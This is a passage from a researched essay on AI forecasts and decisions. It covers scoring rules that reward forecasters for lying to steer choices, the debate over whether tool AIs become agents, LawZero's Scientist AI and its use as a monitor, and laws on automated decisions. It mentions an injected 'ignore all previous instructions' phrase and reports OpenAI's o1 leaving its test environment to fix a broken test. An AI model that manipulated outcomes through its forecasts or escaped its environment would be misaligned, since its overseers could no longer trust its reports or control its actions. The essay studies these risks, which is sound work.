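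Alan Hájek replied in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that people can and should have such credences. Spohn's argument shows that bets measure them poorly, but water still has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it. Being certain that you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it, and people are seldom certain that they will choose rationally. A doctor who has treated 95 of the last 100 similar patients has good evidence about what they will do with the next one, and a colleague who knew this record would use it to predict the doctor's choice.

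Hájek's position seems more plausible, since people often have to plan around choices they haven't made. A doctor who is still comparing treatment with waiting can think that they will probably treat, and tell the pharmacy to have the drug ready. Even if Hájek is right, a 0.95 chance that the doctor will treat is not a reason to treat. A doctor who reads this forecast and stops thinking about the patient has let the software settle the question, although it made no recommendation.

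### When the choice determines the score

Someone worried about performative forecasts could ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. A regulator, for example, could ask how likely a bank is to fail if the regulator lends it money and how likely if it doesn't. These forecasts take the regulator's reaction into account, but only the forecast for the action the regulator takes can ever be checked.

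Suppose a company wants the more likely of two projects to succeed, so it picks the one with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the Brier rule. Project A has a 0.5 chance of success and project B has a 0.1 chance. An honest forecaster gets A chosen and has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B gets B chosen and has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The dishonest forecaster does better because B's failure is easy to predict, and nobody discovers the lie because the company never tries A.

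A forecaster can also gain by lying when paid for improving an existing forecast. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a market gives solar power a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind power 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to choose solar and is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

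Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can always get a single forecaster to be honest.

A model trained only on past cases has no such incentive, because its forecasts can't change what happened. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still arise. A model might search for the report with the best expected score, or it might start to influence outcomes after deployment, even if its training data were all historical. Developers might also keep whichever of several deployed models scores best. In the example of projects A and B, a developer choosing between two models this way would keep the one that got B chosen.

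Chen, Kash and colleagues propose randomising the choice. The company could take the project with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time, and divide the penalty by the probability of choosing that project. The probabilities cancel, so the expected penalty is the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, whichever project has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.34. Reporting 0.05 for A raises the expected penalty to 0.54.

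The drawback is that every option, including bad ones, needs some chance of being chosen. Here the company's chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.46. It could choose the worse project only 1 per cent of the time, but it would have to multiply the penalty by 100 when it did. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) notes that reducing the risk of a bad choice in this way raises the worst possible loss. Hudson adds that training a machine with very small probabilities requires a great deal of data. A hospital would also have to give some patients a treatment it believed was worse, which it could rarely justify.

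Another remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a scheme in which the forecaster recommends an option, the company follows the recommendation, and the forecaster gets something like a share in the project. If success is worth 1 and the share is 10 per cent, recommending A is worth 0.05 to the forecaster and recommending B is worth 0.01. The company can also offer extra shares at rising prices. The forecaster will buy them until the price exceeds what it thinks a share in A is worth, and the point where it stops shows that it expects 0.5 from A.

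Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can strictly reward honesty about the recommendation and its expected utility, but not about the rest of the forecast for that option. A doctor who learns that a treatment has an expected utility of −10 can't tell whether it always causes mild side effects or has a 0.1 chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100. A patient who weighs those outcomes differently would need the separate probabilities. Someone also has to write down the utilities beforehand. The forecaster then has a stake in the outcome, and the person's only part in the decision is to state what they value.

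Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it. Their forecaster is an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, software hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. It therefore can't improve its score by influencing readers, and its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

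That is also the scheme's weakness, because the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with made-up companies whose profits depended partly on the forecast. One company would have earned 6 with no forecast. With a forecast, it earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the published figure. The oracle correctly learned to forecast 6, but when people read this, the company earned 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

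The hidden answers also have to be testable, so an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone gives that treatment when nobody reads the forecast. To learn about every option, a hospital would have to try them all without the oracle's help, which brings back many of the drawbacks of randomising.

Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each by how much better it does than the other. For each project, the company believes whichever forecast is more favourable. If one predictor reports 0.05 for project A and the other honestly reports 0.5, the company chooses A, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is 0.20 worse than the other's. If both are honest, they tie whichever project the company chooses, so neither gains from steering it towards B. Hudson found that this kind of training reduced manipulation in a toy simulation.

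The company has to commit to ignoring the less favourable forecast, even when the two differ widely. Hudson's main proof also assumes both predictors have access to the true probabilities. Two real predictors trained on the same records might make the same mistake about project A, and competition between them wouldn't reveal it.

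## Whether a predictor can remain a tool

The scoring schemes in the previous section were ways to get honest forecasts about a few projects or treatments. Some AI safety researchers consider a similar use for systems that could one day outperform people in every field. They ask whether we could get most of the benefits by building systems that only answer questions, rather than agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals.

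The dispute involves three claims: that a powerful system can predict without having goals, that such a system would be safe, and that people would keep using it only for predictions. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known argument for such systems is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written in 2012, when he helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. It criticised the institute, a research group, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the user reject it. He called this kind of software a tool. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas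 an agent carries it out.

Karnofsky concluded that a very capable AI could run as a tool and would be much safer that way. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, as they can in nearly all existing software, and that a program that only displays its calculations has no goal that it could advance by deceiving the user. He admitted that he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be separated into these steps.

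Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. People can't check that a long DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures a disease, so the program has to choose an explanation to show them. To choose a helpful one, it must predict how each option would change their beliefs, and choosing an explanation for its effect on people is already a way of acting on them.

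This is a good objection to a system that designs plans and explains them. It is weaker against a system that only outputs a probability for a statement someone else wrote, because that system doesn't have to choose an explanation. Karnofsky's tool does more than output probabilities. It is a recommender, in the terms of the hospital example, and someone has to choose the measure it uses to rank the options.

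### Why tools might become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People want results more than advice, and waiting for a person's approval takes time. If software spends five minutes on a case and a person spends another five checking it, making the software infinitely fast would only halve the total time, while a competitor that drops the check could keep getting faster.

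Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person tends to make results worse when the machine alone outperforms the person alone. Chess has a clear winner, though, unlike the doctor's choice between side effects and risk.

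Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Researchers often learn more from the same number of patients when a medical trial can stop early, or move patients to the more promising treatment, than when its plan is fixed. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

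Gwern's argument defines acting too broadly. It counts attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, but a predictor can use attention without affecting anything outside the computer or preferring any outcome. Running experiments does require action, but Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could identify which new data would be useful and a person could decide whether to collect them. Gwern's argument therefore shows that a tool may learn more slowly than an agent, but not that a capable predictor must have goals.

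A tool might also recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the AI itself is an unusually effective resource for carrying it out. If a hospital asked its software for the best way to reduce infections, the correct answer might be to let the software order the tests and treatments. The software could give that answer without deceiving anyone or wanting anything.

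The engineer Eric Drexler was more optimistic in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people mostly want particular jobs done, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and that each job, including developing a new AI service, can have a limited scope, budget and deadline. Society could therefore get every ability it wants from a large collection of services, without building a single agent that pursues its own goals over many years.

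The argument assumes that the services stay limited when people connect them, which is doubtful. If a firm linked a service that forecasts demand to one that sets prices and one that places orders, the combined system would act to increase profit, although none of the services does so alone. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that he assumes concerns about agents are important.

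### The design of Scientist AI

The most detailed current proposal for a pure predictor is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. A few months after the paper, he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

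According to the 2025 paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but to have no goals, and it can affect the world only by outputting probabilities. Under the paper's strict standard, a model has a preference if it counts errors on one class twice as heavily as errors on another, so the infection software that gave missed infections nine times the usual weight would not meet the standard for having no preferences.

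In the original design, one part of the system proposes theories about what causes what, and another uses them to answer questions. The system gives more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory that is three bits longer has to fit the data eight times as well to get the same weight. The system then averages over the theories instead of picking one. If two equally weighted theories put the chance that an action does harm at 0 and 0.2, it reports 0.1. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no risk.

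*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, which starts by changing the training data, because ordinary text comes from people who have goals and make mistakes. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as something someone said. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun goes around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

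This is a possible answer to Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about a language model trained on everything published up to 1633. From a thousand books that follow Ptolemy, a Scientist AI would learn what astronomers believed, but it would still have to estimate whether they were right. During training, when the data include a claim, the system has to consider that one possible explanation for someone making the claim is that it is true. For example, if people in ten towns report an eclipse on the same day, the simplest explanation is that an eclipse occurred.

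The main part of the system, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the probability is 0.05. A second part, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns a probability to each of these and uses them to improve its answer. The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because the Predictor checks the statements it generates.

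Ordinary software called the Scaffold decides whether to release the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm would be if the user saw that figure and if the user saw nothing. If the estimate for showing the figure is 30 per cent, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

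The 2026 paper compares the two estimates by their odds. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 42 in a million would multiply the odds by the same amount, so a single cut-off for this ratio would treat the two answers alike. People still have to choose the cut-off and decide which outcomes count as harm.

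### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

A footballer who forecasts that his team will lose can make the forecast come true by playing badly. LawZero uses this example to explain why a predictor must not learn from the effects of its own forecasts. Under LawZero's rule of consequence invariance, the Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training may depend on what happens after people read its answers. Developers also may not choose between saved versions by comparing how well each version did after release.

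The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The Scaffold can query the Predictor about what would happen if the system answered 0.1 or 0.9, and then choose an answer that would turn out to be correct. For the bank with the panicking depositors, both answers would be correct, so the Scaffold has to choose between them using rules that people wrote and can inspect. The whole system therefore can't be neutral, even though the Predictor can be. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to make sure the answers to such "what if" questions are accurate.

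The rule allows the effects of the Predictor's answers to enter the data for a later version. Harm to patients from a self-fulfilling forecast could therefore later look like ordinary evidence, as it did with the radiotherapy model.

### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Even if training never rewards a predictor for influencing the world, it might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper limits the chance of this with a formula:

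chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If a network's parameters were set at random many times and the resulting predictors were grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the formula would allow any probability up to 1.

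The case for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the Predictor wrongly calls 20 actions safe, and it has a 0.01 chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if one gap in the data causes them all, the chance could be as high as 0.01. The paper leaves out harm from mistakes caused by gaps in the data. Its guarantee is relative to the best conclusions anyone could draw from the data, and the data may not reveal every danger.

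C is harder to judge. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them reliably because the objective rewards accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the objective rewards danger, so training should not favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. A critic could reply that a network might become accurate by developing an internal process with its own goals. They answer that this process would still have to make coordinated errors about safety, which the objective penalises. The formula follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

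Statements whose truth nobody can check pose another problem. A model could learn to report what people would accept as true instead of what is true, and its answers would look the same to us. Researchers call the task of finding out what the model has actually learned "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that his system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The 2026 paper concedes that the Predictor could contain beliefs it can't express in words, so the problem is only partly solved.

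In July 2026, the evidence for Scientist AI was still mainly theoretical. The 2025 paper noted that researchers had tried its inference methods only on short, specialised theories, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting ordinary text into attributed claims but doesn't give a finished method. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and test the system's main parts at scale.

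### Turning a predictor into a planner

Suppose LawZero succeeds and builds a predictor with no goals. Anyone with access to it could write this program:

1. List the available options.
2. For each option A, ask the predictor for P_A(o), the probability of each outcome o if someone takes that option.
3. Calculate EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o).
4. Carry out the option with the highest expected utility.
5. Add what happened to the information the predictor receives, and return to step 1.

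In the infection example, the program would calculate −10 for treating and −15 for waiting, then order the treatment. The predictor would be unchanged. The utilities in step 3 provide the goal, and the connection to the pharmacy in step 4 provides the ability to act. If step 4 instead displayed the results and a doctor decided what to do, the program would be one of Karnofsky's tools.

Bengio and colleagues accept this objection. They write in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then acting on its answers.

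The program is less practical for long plans. If a plan has ten steps with five options at each, there are almost 10 million plans to ask about. The planner therefore needs something that suggests promising options, but an ordinary language model could do that.

Long lists also make it more likely that the chosen plan is one whose utility was overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the estimates of their utility have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 units. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 16 units better than it is. An exact Bayesian calculation would allow for such errors, but a real predictor only approximates one. The 2025 paper warns that planners can discover "false treasures", which exist only in the model. So an honest predictor that is accurate enough for a doctor comparing two treatments may be unreliable for a program that searches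 through thousands of plans.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting public users ask only about facts, and not about what an expert or any other agent would do. This would block the shortcut of asking for an expert's next move, but not step 2, asking what will happen if someone takes a certain action. A doctor needs that answer too, so a system that didn't give it would be of little use for decision support.

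The Scaffold could still withhold dangerous answers. But a user could split a harmful plan into questions that each seem harmless, and the Predictor has no memory of earlier questions. The Scaffold would have to record those questions and include them when it queries the Predictor about harm. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or attempts to trick the system.

### Predicting people without imitating them

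A base language model is also a predictor, but people with goals wrote most of the text it learned to predict. If a prompt describes someone who is trying to win an argument or avoid being fired, the model writes what that person might write. When software carries out what the model writes, the imitation leads to action. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper says that even without further training, a model can become part of an agent in this way.

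Recording who made each statement is meant to prevent this. A Scientist AI learns that a person wrote a threat, and its task is to explain why the person wrote it. LawZero also claims that an instruction hidden in a document, such as "ignore all previous instructions", would have little effect because the system would treat it as a fact about what someone wrote. It adds that this needs more study.

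However, a system that forecasts what people will do has to model their goals well. Someone with full access could ask it how likely a person is to write each possible sentence, then put the most likely ones together. The result would imitate that person, which LawZero wants to avoid. Whether the system imitates people would then depend on who controls access to it and which questions they allow.

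### From assistants to agents

Developers of language models have moved towards building agents, while still calling their products assistants. ChatGPT could only reply in text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its Claude model move a cursor, click and type on a user's computer. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries.

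*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, says that developers build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense, and that training models to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A few striking incidents don't show how often models act this way. The *ACED* tests, in which models ran their own experiments on simulated systems, are better evidence of what agents can do.

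Park and colleagues found that people were more willing to take advice from an AI than to let it act for them, but the study only covered choices about personal tasks. A company that competes on speed may prefer to let the AI act, as Gwern expects.

People can also turn a tool into a decider without changing its software. Gwern argues that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. The radiologists who came to accept more of the blood clots flagged by software may have stopped checking them carefully. If so, the software was in effect making those diagnoses, even though the radiologists still had the authority to disagree.

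Karnofsky responded to the argument that people will build agents to gain an advantage over their rivals. He said that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should be used to stop them. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that technical safeguards are not enough without laws and international treaties. But both positions imply that a tool's safety depends on what people do with it.

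Bengio doesn't expect people to use the Predictor only for answering questions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he discussed new research that he believes could turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would work so well in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late because the leading models are improving so fast. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is working on such agents, but that the published safety case doesn't cover them.

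LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents. The Predictor would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a cut-off. If no person reviewed these cases, the combined system would make the decision rather than support one. The people who chose the cut-off and the list of harms would have made their part of the decision in advance, and nobody would judge the particular case. This may still be a sensible way to control an agent that acts too fast for people to follow.

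## When the law treats machine advice as a decision

Companies that sell forecasts often describe them as information for someone else's decision. In Europe this description has legal consequences, because data protection law gives people rights against automated decisions that they don't have against advice.

### A credit score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not reveal how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and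 its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could count as a decision.

The relevant law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) divides this into three conditions:

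1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

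The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made a decision and so would have no duty to explain the score to people in OQ's position. The bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether German law provides a valid exemption. In a February 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people can demand an understandable explanation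 of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it is far from obvious that a score is a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. Under the ruling, the score's legal status depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications with low scores. The first refuses 98 without looking at anything else, while the second examines each applicant's income and debts and refuses 60. The score is a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second, although SCHUFA calculated it the same way for both.

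Refusal rates can also mislead. A third bank might refuse 98 applicants because their incomes were too low, and would have refused them without any score. To judge how strongly a bank draws on a score, a court needs to know what the bank would have done without it.

### Considering a risk score and relying on it

In a well-known American case, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years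 of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy, and because the score described groups of offenders instead of him and took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that accompanied the score. The court accepted that a sentence based mainly on group data might be unlawful, but held that a judge may consider the score along with other evidence.

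The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A judge may use it to help assess whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, the score relies on group data, the tool may be racially biased, no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and it was not developed for sentencing.

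In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Her distinction is close to the one the CJEU later drew, but the two courts used different evidence. The CJEU looked at what banks usually did after receiving a low score, whereas the Supreme Court of Wisconsin looked at one judge's stated reasons. After Loomis challenged the sentence, that judge said it would have been exactly the same without the score, and the court accepted this.

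The judge may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to play down the score's influence. Randomised trials of risk scores give much better evidence, although they measure a score's average effect rather than its effect on one defendant.

The limits are also hard to follow. A judge who concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community has nearly decided on prison, so the score can influence whether the offender goes to prison even though it is not supposed to determine that. The law professor Christopher Slobogin said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

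The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

### Preparatory tasks and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it. High-risk purposes include hiring and the administration of justice. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the trade body Leaseurope, notes that they also include judging a person's creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems have extra duties, so they have a reason to argue that their product only assists people.

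Article 6(3) gives them a limited way to do so. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas sets out:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
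- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment

BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists summarising documents, tidying up their language and finding duplicates as tasks that can count as preparatory under the AI Act, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. The CJEU had already classified SCHUFA's scoring as profiling, so a credit score can't count as preparatory, even at a bank that examines every application carefully.

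The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the exemption hard to abuse. A developer can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising the system for them. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that isn't high-risk takes on the developer's duties. This could happen to a bank that used a general chatbot to score borrowers. Cuatrecasas adds that a component can't use the exemption if it belongs to a larger system, including one made of AI agents, whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a developer could claim the exemption by splitting one decision into many preparatory tasks.

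According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class under the draft, because it doesn't change what the system is for. But it can support an argument that the system plays only a limited or preparatory role.

High-risk systems must have human oversight. Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover what overseers know and are allowed to do, but they don't set a minimum time for each case. An overseer who is aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output can still do so.

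None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty. Organisations must now support their staff in developing an understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines, which will not be binding. Only the CJEU can settle what "materially influencing" a decision means.

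### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

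The British test concerns what the person did, while the SCHUFA ruling, which doesn't bind British courts, concerns how much the score mattered, so they can give different answers. If a loan officer studies an application for an hour and then follows the score, as the bank nearly always does, the involvement may be meaningful even though the score plays a determining role. The answer also matters less in Britain, because the Act allows most automated decisions as long as people can get information, make their case, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

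The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. In earlier guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, said that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system's output and can't show they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count in law as solely automated.

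In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers who had lost their work with Uber. The company had used software to detect suspected fraud and then closed the drivers' accounts. Uber said that a team of employees reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because it had provided too little information about the reviewers' qualifications.

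California's 2026 law against dismissals decided by AI alone raises the same problem, because an employer can always have a manager click "approve". The state's privacy regulations provide a more detailed test, though they were written for a different law and businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Under these regulations, a person is involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A manager who approved 50 dismissals without opening a file would not meet the second requirement, even if they had the authority to refuse.

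### Medical software and military targets

American medical law focuses on whether the professional can check the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must give recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

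The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, read these conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance. It held that software went beyond support if it gave the probability of a specific disease or was meant for urgent decisions. The hospital's forecast of 0.15 would therefore have made its software a medical device, while a program that listed several treatments with the evidence for each might have escaped regulation. A doctor can check the evidence for a treatment more easily than the origin of a number, even though a list of treatments seems closer to a decision than a probability does.

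In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Software that detects blood clots on scans is still a device, however carefully radiologists check its results, because it analyses images.

Armed forces use decision support to suggest targets, and a mistake can kill people who have no chance to appeal. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that such systems can help commanders, for instance by showing where civilians are. But it maintains that people must make the legal judgements about an attack, and need time to deliberate and ways to check the output against other sources. The United States accepts more automation. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that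 automating the selection and engagement of targets could reduce harm to civilians. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each target.

Even when a person approves each target, the approval may involve little scrutiny. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify targets independently.

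### Tests of real human involvement

These laws and rulings use different words, but several practical tests recur in them:

| Test | Evidence that a person is deciding | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Time | They can examine the individual case before acting | The FDA's 2022 guidance, the Red Cross's position |
| Information | They see the basis for the advice and evidence from other sources | The Cures Act, California's privacy regulations, *Loomis* |
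| Competence | They can interpret the output and know its limits | The AI Act, the Uber ruling |
| Authority | They can reject the advice without needing permission | The AI Act, British guidance |
| Actual rejections | They sometimes do reject it, for good reasons | SCHUFA, British guidance |

An organisation can meet the tests of competence and authority on paper, with a training certificate and a job description, but the time a clerk has for each case is easy to measure. A clerk who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

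The rejection rate is the most revealing figure, but it is easy to misread. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted corrections officials who expected staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't take into account. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 900 of them right, and a reviewer reverses 100 at random. The reviewer matches the expected 10 per cent, but on average corrects 10 mistakes and creates 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 82 per cent. A low rate can be equally misleading, because a reviewer should seldom disagree with a nearly perfect system. An organisation would learn more by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

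### Green's objection to human oversight

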